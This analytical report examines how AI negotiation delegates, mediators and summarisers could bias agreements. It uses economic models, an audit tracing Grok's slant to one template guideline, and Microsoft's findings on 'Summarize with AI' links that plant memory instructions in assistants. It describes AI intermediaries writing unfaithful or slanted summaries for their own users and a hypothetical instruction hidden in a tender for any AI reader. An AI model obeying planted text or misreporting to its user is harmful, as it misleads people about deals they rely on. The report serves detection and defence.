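Opening offers also influence people, and this experiment had no human negotiators for comparison. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four models with people and found that the models anchored near the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their bargaining power or the context, while people adjusted to both. If AI delegates open at an extreme and the final price follows the opening, much of the outcome depends on who goes first.

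Suppose the baker and the café owner each send a delegate to settle the price of the oven. If the seller's delegate opens at €8,800, they may well finish above €8,000. If the buyer's opens at €6,200, they may finish below €7,000. An online marketplace that always let the seller's delegate speak first would favour sellers in every transaction, without a false or slanted word in any message. An intermediary could shift a single deal by changing only one number in the first message.

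Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3 and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to the newest models, which may keep to their owners' priorities better. The researchers also did not assign the opening price at random, so they showed that final prices followed opening prices, but not that opening prices caused the difference. A company could test its own delegate cheaply by running the same negotiation many times with different opening offers and measuring how much the final price changes.

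A person who reads the delegate's report afterwards may notice an odd result, provided that the report is accurate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) classifies misbehaviour by AI delegates in negotiation games, including misbehaviour towards the delegate's own user as well as deception of the other side. For misbehaviour towards the user, it draws on earlier findings that models write unfaithful summaries and leave out details. If the café owner's delegate reports "agreed at €8,100 after firm bargaining", he would need the full log to learn that the baker's delegate had named the first price and his own had barely argued.

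## How much could a biased intermediary shift an agreement?

There is little experimental evidence on how far a deliberately biased intermediary could shift a deal, but mathematical models of closely related situations from economics, political science and computer science can give rough estimates. These estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions, and are most useful for showing what an intermediary would need to know to shift a deal and what would stop it.

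### Exaggerating how firm the other side is

Suppose a company buys from 1,000 small suppliers, and each asks for €500 more than the company has offered. Firm suppliers will walk away without the extra money, while flexible ones will accept the original offer. The company knows that 30% of suppliers are firm, but not which ones. Each deal is worth €1,000 to the company at the original price, so paying the extra €500 makes sense only if the supplier is at least 50% likely to be firm. At 30%, the company refuses everyone and loses 300 deals, worth €300,000 at the original price.

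An AI tool now reads the suppliers' correspondence and labels each supplier "firm" or "flexible". If the labels are always right, she pays each of the 300 firm suppliers the extra €500, for a total of €150,000, and loses no deals.

A tool that favoured the suppliers could do better for them, even if the buyer knew exactly how it worked. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability .3 and convicts if that reaches .5, and the prosecutor chooses an investigation that will produce as many convictions as possible. In the buyer's case, the equivalent is to label every firm supplier "firm", and 3/7 of the flexible ones too. That makes 300 + 300 = 600 "firm" labels, half of them correct. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

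P(firm, given the label "firm") = .3 / (.3 + .7 × 3/7) = .3 / .6 = .5,

which is just enough to make her pay. She concedes to 60% of the suppliers instead of 30%.

Knowing the rule still partly protects her. However the tool assigns its labels, her beliefs after seeing them must average out to the 30% she started with (here .6 × .5 + .4 × 0 = .3), so they can reach 50% in at most .3/.5 = 60% of cases. If only 10% of suppliers were firm, the limit would be 20%.

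With the slanted labels, the 600 concessions cost her €300,000, the same amount she would have lost without the tool. Honest labels would have saved her €150,000 of that.

This kind of gain also depends on the buyer making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sign or walk away. If she were instead adjusting a price offer gradually, adding €5 for every percentage point of probability that a supplier was firm, her average increase would be €150 under any labelling rule she understood.

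Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender fixes the reporting rule in advance and cannot change individual reports afterwards. A human go-between would rarely make such a commitment, but software that applies the same instructions to every message comes fairly close to it. Their theory also assumes that the user knows the rule, which is less realistic. Kamenica (2019) explains that the theory concerns people who understand how their information is generated, and hardly anyone understands this about a commercial language model.

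If the buyer wrongly believes the labels are honest, the 60% limit no longer applies. Each "firm" label convinces her completely, so the tool can apply it to all 1,000 suppliers. She pays €500,000, which is €200,000 more than she would have lost with no tool. She might become suspicious if she never met a flexible supplier, but the 3/7 rule would be much harder to notice. In ten negotiations, that rule produces six "firm" labels on average when she expects three, but honest labels would also produce six or more in about 5% of such batches.

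The tool also has to know which suppliers are firm, and it can't rely on asking them, because a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff the mediator (Kydd 2003, *Which Side Are You On?*). Salamanca (2023) shows in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* that a mediator who has to get the facts from the party he favours can never do better for that party than one who sees the truth directly. The 60% is therefore an upper limit, and a human mediator may fall well short of it. An AI system with access to a supplier's drafts and internal notes could come closer.

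### Putting forward one package and not another

A mediator can favour one party without reporting anything about the other. Suppose a supplier and a buyer can settle on either of two packages. One is worth 70 points to the supplier and 50 to the buyer, and the other is worth 50 to the supplier and 70 to the buyer. Walking away is worth 40 to each, so both would accept either package. If the mediator only proposes the one worth 70 to the supplier, the buyer gets 20 points less than she would have from the other.

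A fairer comparison is with a mediator who proposes each package half the time, so that both parties average 60 points. Against this baseline, the bias moves 10 points from the buyer to the supplier. Both packages are worth 120 points in total, so an evaluation based only on joint gains would score the two mediators the same.

The bias can also reduce the combined value of the agreement to both sides. In the jersey dispute, for example, the buyer would lose far more from a partial refund than the seller would gain.

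Understanding the mediator's habits helps the buyer less here than it did with the labels. If she knows that it favours suppliers, she can guess that a better package exists, but she still has to work out what it contains. If she works it out, she can propose it herself, so the bias has the most effect when the terms are complicated and the parties are short of time. People are also likely to want a mediator in these conditions, and AI mediators have suggested trade-offs far more often than untrained human ones.

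### Small edits over many rounds

The editing biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured in single posts were mostly small. The researchers also built a mathematical model of how people's opinions change as they keep reading one another's edited messages. Their model extends a standard model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

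Each position is a number from 0 to 1. In a climate negotiation, for example, 0 might mean no carbon tariff and 1 a full tariff. In every round, each party's new position is a weighted average of its starting position and the positions it perceives in the messages it receives. The weight on its starting position is its stubbornness, λ.

The AI changes each position *x* on the way to the reader, into

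*m* *x* + (1 − *m*) ν.

The transformation strength *m* is the share of the sender's position that remains after the AI's edit, so despite its name, a smaller *m* means the AI has a stronger influence. The neutral point ν is the position the AI leaves unchanged and pulls all others towards. It is neutral only in that sense and may be far from the middle.

If the average starting position is *x̄*, a single round of editing shifts the average message by (1 − *m*)(ν − *x̄*), which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. Once positions have settled, the shift in the average position is the one-off bias multiplied by

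(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

This formula holds if everybody is equally stubborn and everybody's total influence on others is the same.

If two delegations have an average position of .5 and stubbornness of .3, and the AI has *m* = .8 and ν = .8, the one-off bias is .2 × .3 = .06. The multiplier is .7 / (.3 + .7 × .2) = .7/.44, or about 1.59, so the average position eventually moves by about .095, from .5 to .595. Most of the shift happens within three rounds, with the average reaching .542 after one, .566 after two and .579 after three.

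If the delegations start at .3 and .7 and respond only to each other's messages, they settle at about .46 and .54 without the AI, and at .56 and .63 with it. With the AI, the delegation that opposed the tariff crosses the midpoint, and the one that supported it concedes less than half as much as it would without the AI.

The repeated exchange amplifies the bias only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so sufficiently stubborn parties dampen it. If both delegations' instructions raised λ to .6, the multiplier would fall to .59 and the final shift to about .035. Even with no stubbornness, the average could not move beyond the AI's neutral point.

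Tsirtsis and colleagues found final shifts of up to 8.9 times the one-off bias in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with an AI editing the posts of 60% of them. A large multiple of a tiny bias can still be a small change. We can also infer little from these simulations about two delegations, and the two-party calculation above only illustrates the formula.

More importantly for bargaining, the model has no reservation points, so a position can drift past the worst terms a party would accept, where a real negotiator would stop. The model is better suited to describing what each side comes to see as a reasonable request than what it finally signs. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring such effects on a real platform would need a large user study.

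In *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*, Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021) used the underlying model, without an AI in it, to represent 295 meetings held between 2001 and 2015 leading up to the Paris climate agreement. In their version, each meeting starts from the positions where the previous one ended, so a stubborn party resists moving from its latest position rather than its original one.

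This would make a persistent bias much more serious. Adding the same AI to such a chain of meetings would move the average from .5 to .595 in the first meeting, .661 in the second and .705 in the third, and eventually to the AI's own .8. Governments can prevent some of this by returning to their original instructions between meetings. Bernardo and colleagues also treat opinions as abstract quantities not tied to particular climate issues. Their simulated talks reached consensus in about the same time as the real ones, but this does not show that positions on a treaty clause move as the equations predict.

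### Walking away and asking someone else

A party's alternatives set a hard limit on all of these effects. In the oven sale, any price between €6,000 and €9,000 is better for both than no deal, so a mediator that favoured the baker could push the price at most €1,500 above the midpoint of €7,500. If the café owner finds another oven for €8,000, the mediator could add at most €500. This limit protects him less if he asks the same AI system to look for other ovens, because it could fail to find the cheaper one.

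Parties can also refuse to use a biased intermediary. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how parties in a conflict choose mediators, predicts that when each side has important private information, they will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too high. It also predicts that biased mediators, once accepted, can be as effective as unbiased ones at promoting peace, though the terms of that peace may not be fair.

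Refusing a mediator can also hurt a party, because it may look like an admission of weakness. In Salamanca's model, one party has private information, such as how strong it is, and must decide whether to accept a mediator who favours the other side. If only strong parties accepted, a refusal would reveal weakness. The party therefore makes the same choice whether it is strong or weak, and may accept a mediator it would rather avoid. It refuses when the conflict is so severe that the mediation would harm it whether it is strong or weak. A small supplier whose largest customer insists on a particular AI negotiation platform could be in a similar position.

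A second source of information can limit the intermediary's influence. Suppose the buyer with 1,000 suppliers also telephones each one and correctly judges whether the supplier is firm 80% of the time. If the tool labels a supplier "firm" but the call suggests otherwise, her estimate of the probability that the supplier is firm falls from .5 to .2, and she refuses. Under the 3/7 rule, she now concedes in only 30% of cases. A tool designed around her calls could assign labels differently, but it could not raise her concessions above about 43%, compared with 38% if she relied on the calls alone. These figures assume that the two sources err independently, so they would not apply if the same AI also summarised her calls, because she would then have only one source.

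In the opinion model, a direct channel helps less. If half of the delegations' communication bypasses the AI, the one-off bias is halved to .03, but the final shift falls only from .095 to .057, because delegations talking directly still pass on some of the bias they have already absorbed.

Another option is to use several intermediaries with different loyalties. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) argues that peace efforts benefit when some mediators lean towards the government and others towards the rebels, because each side then has less reason to fear that the other will break its promises. Two AI advisers with opposite biases could not offer that security, but they might suggest packages that one adviser alone would have left out.

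### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

An intermediary has no influence if nobody believes it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a company that reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the government has interfered with it. The same reasoning applies to the buyer's tool. Suppose its labels are honest unless the suppliers have secretly paid for every label to read "firm". If she puts the chance of this at *r*, a "firm" label raises her estimate to .3 / (.3 + .7*r*), which is below .5 whenever *r* is more than 3/7, or about 43%. Above that threshold, she ignores the labels and refuses everybody. She then loses the same 300 deals that she was losing before she had the tool. If the labels were honest all along, trusting them would have saved those deals.

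A biased intermediary can also overreach by accident if it misjudges how much evidence its user needs. The 3/7 rule leaves no margin for error. If the buyer actually wanted to be 55% sure, the same labels would produce no concessions. Robertson finds a similar weakness in the courtroom version of the model, where persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates the judge's loss aversion.

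Kydd argues that a party judging whether its opponent will fight should trust a mediator who favors its own side more than a neutral one. He compares two attempts at mediation. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent word to the Argentine junta that Britain would fight. This was true, but General Galtieri did not believe it. Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have had a reason to say it even if it were false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milošević, and a Russian source later said that the Russians had told Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's proposals. On Kydd's account, he believed the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged an unnecessary concession.

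A neutral mediator who only wants to avoid a breakdown has Haig's problem with both parties. Telling each that the other is determined makes both more generous and an agreement more likely, whether or not it is true. In Kydd's model, the temptation to lie is strong. With his illustrative values, a party that hears nothing from the mediator offers its opponent 55% of what is in dispute. It would offer 58% if it believed a warning that the opponent is probably determined, and 50% if it believed the opposite. A mediator who privately thinks the opponent will probably back down can tell the truth and accept a 20% risk of conflict, or lie and cut the risk to 3%.

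In this example, the mediator prefers to tell the truth only if she cares about the terms at least .78 times as much as the party she is advising. Above 1.38 times, she is so opposed to concessions that she would hide a real threat. Only a mediator between these limits is believable, and a neutral one, at zero, is far below the lower limit. Her word also makes no difference if the party is already almost certain either way.

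Kydd's argument implies, oddly, that a party will concede more when the mediator is on its side. He cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. But he admits that many of these mediators were great powers that could also threaten or reward their allies. This matters when looking for bias in an AI mediator, because the mediator was not necessarily working against the party that conceded the most.

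Other researchers disagree with Kydd. Salamanca reviews a similar model by Rauchhaus in which impartial mediators do better than biased ones. Kydd later attributed the contradiction to different definitions of bias. *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues from qualitative evidence that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. In Salamanca's own model, the direction of the bias usually makes no difference, because the mediator has no stake in the outcome and commits to a reporting plan that both sides know. The direction matters only when the parties' interests are far apart but the informed party is unlikely to want to mislead the other. In that case, a mediator who favours the informed party protects it by passing on no information.

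The model that best fits an AI mediator depends on who controls it and what they reward. If its instructions are public and nobody can secretly change them, it resembles Salamanca's mediator, and its users can allow for any bias. If a platform tunes it to close as many deals as possible, it has the same incentive as Kydd's neutral mediator, and both parties would be right to discount its warnings that the other side is about to walk away.

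An AI adviser that appears to work for its user is in a stronger position. If the café owner's own assistant tells him that the baker will not go below €8,000, he has the same reason to believe it that Milošević had to believe Chernomyrdin. But Russia's sympathies were public knowledge, while the café owner may not know that the company behind his assistant earns a commission from sellers.

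## Who could bias an intermediary, and what cases are known?

The company behind the café owner's assistant could bias it, and so could his employer, the baker or a stranger with a website. Bias can also arise without anyone intending it. The table lists the possible sources and the evidence each would leave.

| Source of the bias | Who could gain | Access needed | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
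| Training | Whichever side the lean happens to help | None beyond ordinary development | A pattern across many outputs |
| The provider's instructions | Whichever side the wording happens to help | Writing the product's standing instructions | The instructions, if the provider keeps or publishes them |
| The provider's own interest | The provider, its owner, its advertisers or a government it wants to please | Control of the training or the instructions | Contracts and internal messages, which users rarely see |
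| The party that selects or configures the tool | That party | A choice of product, or an administrator's account | Settings and test results, in that party's hands |
| Outsiders who plant text | The company or government behind the text | A page, document or link that the system will read | The planted text, and anything the assistant saved from it |

### Bias that nobody chose

Models from several developers leaned in largely similar directions when they edited posts on contested topics, without being told to. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this is because the companies trained them on much the same internet text.

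A buyer who doubts her assistant's summary may ask a second company's model for another one. If both models share a bias, their agreement will reassure her without showing that the summary is accurate.

Such a bias benefits some parties by chance. For instance, if models tend to soften complaints, they help suppliers who deliver late and hurt the customers who complain. No supplier arranged this, and the developer may not know about it. A customer who noticed the pattern would have good evidence that the model is biased, but no evidence that anyone had done something wrong.

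### One guideline on X

The best-documented case of a provider's instructions affecting how people understand one another comes from the social network X. Its "Explain this post" feature uses Grok, a model made by xAI, to give readers background on a post. The template with Grok's instructions is public, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild and test the feature.

The researchers took 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They ran each post through Grok five times, and each time Grok answered with three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

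When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers defined two measures of this imbalance:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

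Grok favoured the pro-life side, mostly by backing its posts more often and only slightly by contradicting the other side's posts more often. After an adjustment for repeated claims about the same post, the support bias was .24 (95% interval .09 to .38) and the opposition bias was .04 (.01 to .08). Both would be zero if Grok treated the two camps alike.

The template contains four guidelines on what makes a good answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues reran the test with each one removed in turn. The first, a request for context and backstory only, made the claims more neutral. The fourth, a request for scientific studies, made them less neutral. The third, a request that Grok provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", added .20 to the support bias and .05 to the opposition bias ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic about one's opinions). Without the third guideline,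 neither bias was statistically significant.

The removal test is more convincing than the original imbalance. That imbalance could have arisen because the pro-life posts in the sample made claims that were easier to back up, or because GPT-5.4 labelled the two sides unevenly. Neither explains why removing the guideline reduced the bias, since the posts and the judge stayed the same. However, the test covered only one topic, and it used a replica that ran through xAI's programming interface, so the live button may behave differently.

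The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this effect. The same could happen in a negotiation tool. The instruction "Question any price above the recent average" can only work against sellers, even though it sounds like a sensible guard against typing errors. In the oven sale, it would make the assistant question the baker's €8,800 but not a very low counter-offer.

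### Providers with something to gain

A provider can bias its own product because it already controls the training, the instructions and the choice of model. Its motive could be commercial, such as a fee on every completed sale, or political, such as a wish to stay on good terms with a government. If a ministry runs its own model, that removes the company's motive, but the other side then has to trust the ministry.

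The X audit identified the sentence that biased Grok's answers, but not why it was added. Repeated tests on outputs cannot reveal the reason, because accidental and deliberate bias can look identical. Proving a motive would require company emails and contracts that show who asked for the guideline, whether they had seen its effect, and who profited.

Providers can also change or withdraw a tool before anyone examines it. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention that LinkedIn discontinued a button for improving users' posts after offering it for more than two years. Even after an innocent withdrawal like this, a company that wants to know in 2028 why its 2026 letters sounded so accommodating may find that the version of the tool that edited them no longer exists.

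### The party that sets up the tool

Businesses that buy an AI system can usually add their own standing instructions, and a few lines may be enough to change which side it favours. When Tsirtsis and colleagues gave a model an ideological viewpoint, its bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and in some cases reversed. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore override a bias the model learned in training, without technical skill.

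A retailer may fairly tell its own delegate to bargain hard. But if it invites suppliers to settle disputes through a supposedly neutral mediator whose instructions it wrote, the suppliers will trust the mediator's proposals too much. The instructions would prove the bias, but they are stored in the retailer's account, and the retailer has the most reason to delete them.

A party can also gain an advantage without writing any instructions. Some summarisers write more positive summaries than others, so a seller could try several and recommend the most positive one for joint use. The settings would look normal, and only the seller's own trial runs would show that the choice was deliberate.

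### Text planted for an assistant to read

Outsiders don't need an account with the provider to bias an assistant, because assistants read web pages, emails and attachments that anyone can write. If an assistant treats a sentence in a document as an instruction from its user, the document's author can influence what it does.

Some companies already try to bias AI assistants in their favor. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that 60 days of monitoring links in email traffic turned up about 50 different planted prompts from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services. Most of the companies used a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such notes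 between conversations, so one click could affect advice given weeks later.

The companies were legitimate businesses, one of which sold security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add, and their makers market them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers. The more aggressive prompts inserted whole passages of advertising copy into the assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many readers clicked or what they bought afterwards. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a compromised assistant's advice is hypothetical. The company sells software that searches for these links, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, though the intent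 of the prompts it reproduces is clear enough.

This kind of manipulation leaves better evidence than most other kinds, although Microsoft calls it invisible. Many assistants let users view their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. Security teams can search old emails and chat messages for links that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source".

In a negotiation, the other party has a better opportunity to bias an assistant than any advertiser does, because it sends documents that the assistant has to read. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents and emails can also affect an assistant. A supplier might hide an instruction in its tender for any AI reader to describe the delivery terms as standard. A buyer who reads only the summary may never look for the penalty clause. But the instruction would stay in the file under the supplier's name, which would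 be a serious risk for a supplier that hopes to sell to her again.

Governments could aim text at models on a larger scale. A state in a border dispute might publish thousands of articles giving its version of the history, so that models are trained on them or find them in a web search. A mediator who then asked an assistant for neutral background could receive that version. The articles would be public, but it would be hard to prove that they had biased a particular answer, because many sources contribute to it. Microsoft's findings are little help in predicting how well this would work, because the companies gave assistants direct orders, while a state would be relying on repetition.

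### Interpreters who changed the message

Diplomats have long relied on intermediaries whose work they cannot check, and their usual precaution is to bring their own interpreter. In *When Words Are Weapons*, a professional interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations (2025) gives two reasons for this besides accuracy. Their own interpreter is a witness to what was said, and the other side's interpreter may pass on whatever he learns about their thinking. A company that negotiates through its counterpart's AI platform faces both problems, since the counterpart may hold the only full log and may be able to read its drafts.

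Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, went without this precaution in early 2025. *Trump envoy relied on Kremlin interpreter in meetings with Putin* (Simmons, Lee and colleagues, 2025, NBC News) reported that Witkoff, who does not speak Russian, used the Kremlin's interpreters when he met Vladimir Putin. NBC's sources were one American and two Western officials, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*. RBC-Ukraine's *Witkoff breaches diplomatic protocol by meeting Putin without US interpreter* dates the meetings to 11 February, 13 March and 11 April. A White House spokeswoman replied that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols", which does not address who interpreted. The reports do not establish that the interpreters mistranslated anything.

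People may not know whom an interpreter works for. Haqqin.az's *На переговоры с Путиным отправили переводчика Трампа*, citing the Russian outlet Agentstvo, says that an interpreter from Russia's foreign ministry once worked for Witkoff while passing as American embassy staff. The AI equivalent would be a tool that one company sells under its own name but another secretly runs.

By January 2026, the Americans had brought their own interpreter. Agentstvo's *Trump's interpreter was sent to talks at the Kremlin* identified him as the interpreter from Trump's meeting with Putin in Alaska, but his translation was later disputed.

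On 12 November 2026, Witkoff and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, met Putin in Moscow, and the Kremlin published about half an hour of video. The Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat compared the Americans' English with their interpreter's Russian. The fullest account of its findings in another outlet is Главком's *Перекладач Трампа спотворював заяви американців на переговорах із Путіним*, from Ukraine. The main differences were these:

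| What the Americans said | What their interpreter said in Russian |
|---|---|
| Kushner consistently spoke of a "war" | A "conflict", and once an "armed conflict" |
| Witkoff hoped to announce another three-way meeting soon, which European representatives would join | The same, without the Europeans |
| Kushner said they would see President Zelensky next and try to make progress together | They would tell Zelensky the results and try to persuade him to take one of the chosen paths |
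| Kushner wanted progress that would end the war and prevent new ones | A "security architecture" for Russia, Ukraine and the continent, a phrase central to Moscow's own demands |

The interpreter's sentence about Zelensky probably matters most, because it turned a plan to talk to him into a promise to press him. If Zelensky later refused, the Americans would appear to have failed at something they never offered to do. *Какво казват Къшнър и Уиткоф на Путин и какво предава преводачът им*, a Bulgarian report, shows the difference by printing the two versions one after the other. It is uncertain how much the change affected Putin, because he speaks some English, as Simmons and colleagues mention, and may have understood the original.

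Anyone who knows both languages can verify the differences themselves by watching the video. Two Finnish outlets documented them, according to *USA's tolk ændrede amerikanernes budskaber under fredsforhandlinger med Putin* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) in the Danish daily Jyllands-Posten. However, searches found no account by a large international news organisation, and Главком quotes no American reply.

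The reason for the changes is only alleged. Hannu Himanen, a former Finnish ambassador to Moscow, said the interpreter apparently translated either the way he wished his superiors would speak or the way he thought the Russians would like. A commentator on Ukraine's 24 Канал went further and called it a game played by intelligence services, although he was unsure which side had supplied the interpreter. The changes may also have been innocent. Witkoff himself said "conflict", so the interpreter may have settled on one word for both men. Himanen also noticed that nobody else in the American delegation was taking notes, so the interpreter had to write in a hurry and may well have used stock phrases as a result.

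Ilta-Sanomat found many inaccuracies. The ones that other outlets repeated mostly favor Moscow, but outlets would naturally choose those to repeat. To show a bias, someone would have to count the errors for and against Moscow across the whole half hour.

### Errors on one's own side, and in the record

A delegation's own interpreter can still leave its leader badly informed. *Putin* (2025), by the Hungarian news site Telex, compares Putin's public greeting to Viktor Orbán on 28 November 2025 with what the interpreter, apparently Hungary's own, told Orbán. Putin said that their views on some issues, including international affairs, did not necessarily converge, but the interpreter told Orbán that their cooperation at the international level was also good. When Putin complained that trade had fallen by 23%, the interpreter said only that last year had brought changes and had not been easy.

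Nearly all of these changes removed something awkward or precise. A nervous interpreter with a poor memory might do this, and language models often do it to a text. Orbán had no obvious reason to ask for a repeat, because every sentence he heard was fluent and suited the occasion. The comparison covers only the greetings before the cameras. A similar error about a gas price in the talks that followed would have mattered more.

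Trump says he has caught interpreters distorting his words. Press.lv's *Трамп о проблеме, возникшей во время его переговоров с Путиным* quotes him as saying that he grew suspicious when a long sentence of his came out at a quarter of the length, and that one interpreter changed his meaning because she disagreed with it. He did not say which talks he meant, so nobody can check the story. A listener can judge length without knowing the language, but that would not have exposed the sentence about Zelensky, which grew longer in Russian.

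Whoever writes up a meeting afterwards has a similar power. *Kremlin 'embellishes' Trump's address to Putin in transcript of trilateral summit* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports Agentstvo's finding that the Kremlin's transcript of talks in Shenzhen in November 2026 changed how Trump had addressed Putin. The change was small, and the transcript could be compared with a video. Many companies now let an AI system write the minutes of their calls. If nobody kept a recording and both sides later rely on the minutes to settle what they agreed, an error in them becomes the agreed version.

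### Has an AI intermediary steered a real negotiation?

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a biased AI intermediary influencing a negotiation or contract. The X audit traced a bias to its cause, but the people whose posts Grok explained were not negotiating with anyone. Microsoft found companies trying to plant recommendations but did not link any of these attempts to a signed contract. The Moscow talks were a real negotiation, but the intermediary was human.

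The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has not happened. The changes in Moscow came to light because the Kremlin published a video, journalists in Helsinki understood both languages, and the war made half an hour of diplomatic talk worth their time. When a parts supplier exchanges forty messages with a customer's AI platform, no outsider examines them in this way. If the platform took 2% off his price, he would probably assume the customer had bargained hard.

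Investigators can't repeat a meeting under the same conditions to see whether an interpreter would leave out the Europeans again. With an AI system, they could submit the same message a hundred times and count how often the system distorted it, provided that someone had kept the message and the provider still offered that version of the model.

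## Can comparing messages reveal that their meaning was changed?

The Finnish journalists who examined the Moscow talks compared the interpreter's Russian with what the Americans had said. A negotiator can check an AI intermediary in the same way, without seeing inside the model, if she has both the original message and the system's version of it.

Some differences are inevitable, since a summary has to leave things out and a translation replaces nearly every word. The difficult part is picking out those that would change what the reader does.

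### What to compare

Suppose the baker writes to the café owner, "If you can pay by Friday, the oven is yours for €8,000, delivery included. I can't promise delivery before the 20th. I'd rather keep the baking trays, but I could be persuaded." The café owner's email program gives him this summary: "The seller is keeping the baking trays. She offers the oven for €8,000, a fair price, with free delivery on the 20th."

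A comparison should cover at least these features:

- Facts and figures: the price and the 20th are in both versions, so a program that only checked the summary's numbers would find nothing wrong.
- Conditions: the price depended on payment by Friday, but the summary offers it to him whenever he pays.
- Strength of commitment: an earliest possible delivery date has become a promised one, and a mild preference about the trays has become a decision.
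- Order and emphasis: the trays have moved from last place to first, so the offer now opens with a refusal.
- Tone: "I could be persuaded" invited a counter-offer, and nothing in the summary does.
- Additions and omissions: the Friday deadline is missing, and "a fair price" is the summariser's own opinion.

### Checking the claims one by one

An entailment model estimates whether a statement follows from a given text. To check a summary, a program splits it into single claims and tests whether the original supports each one. This can find additions and exaggerations, such as the "fair price" and the promised delivery date. The program then runs the check in the other direction, testing whether the summary supports each claim in the original, which can find omissions, such as the Friday deadline. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used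 both directions on medical notes that models had rewritten. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the same two-way check for comparing a negotiated contract clause, such as a cap on damages, with the standard template.

These checkers make many mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) built a checker and tested it on a public benchmark of 29,320 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published result. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so guessing would score 50%. They also ran two commercial checkers separately, which accepted about 89% of the supported claims but caught only about 67% of the unsupported ones. At these rates, a checker would raise about two false alarms on a letter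 with twenty accurate claims, and would miss about one in three real distortions.

Performance also varies widely with the type of text. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 91% on one of the benchmark's eleven datasets and 60% on another. It scored 80% on the meeting summaries, probably the dataset closest to negotiation.

Two checkers with similar overall accuracy can differ in how many unsupported claims they accept. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a much cheaper model on 495 claims. The models' balanced accuracies were within a point of each other, at about 73 to 74%, but the cheaper model accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. A company choosing a checker should ask what share of unsupported claims it accepts, as well as its overall accuracy.

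*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports much better results on claims from AI search answers. Three models each agreed with one human annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims, and Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported ones. But the researchers picked half of the claims from those Gemini had already judged unsupported, which can make its misses look rarer than they would be in ordinary text. None of these tests used offers or diplomatic notes.

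Adding checks for specific kinds of error can help. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) found that a medical fact-checker's precision fell by more than 8% without its separate checks for numbers and negation. What a contract requires often depends on details like "30 days" or "not".

A model asked which of two versions is better can be swayed by the order in which they appear. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tested this with pairs of explanations, one containing only verified statements and the other unverified. The model was given every pair in both orders and picked whichever came first 83% of the time. On average it also preferred the unverified text, which was more fluent. It had no access to the evidence, so the test measured its preferences rather than its accuracy. Even so, anyone using a model to compare two versions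 should run the comparison in both orders and give it the original.

### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder to detect than additions because they leave no text in the output to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what someone had removed from a text, and they did poorly. They did worse when less was missing, which suggests that one dropped condition in a long letter would be especially hard to find.

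Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried an indirect method. They change one fact in the original, leave the summary alone, and measure how likely a language model finds that summary before and after the change. If a summary of the baker's letter mentions Friday, it becomes a less likely summary once her letter says Monday. If the summary never mentions the deadline, its likelihood should hardly move. In symbols, the effect of a fact on a summary *S* is

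Δ = ℓ(*S* | original) − ℓ(*S* | altered original),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). A Δ near zero suggests that the summary omits the fact.

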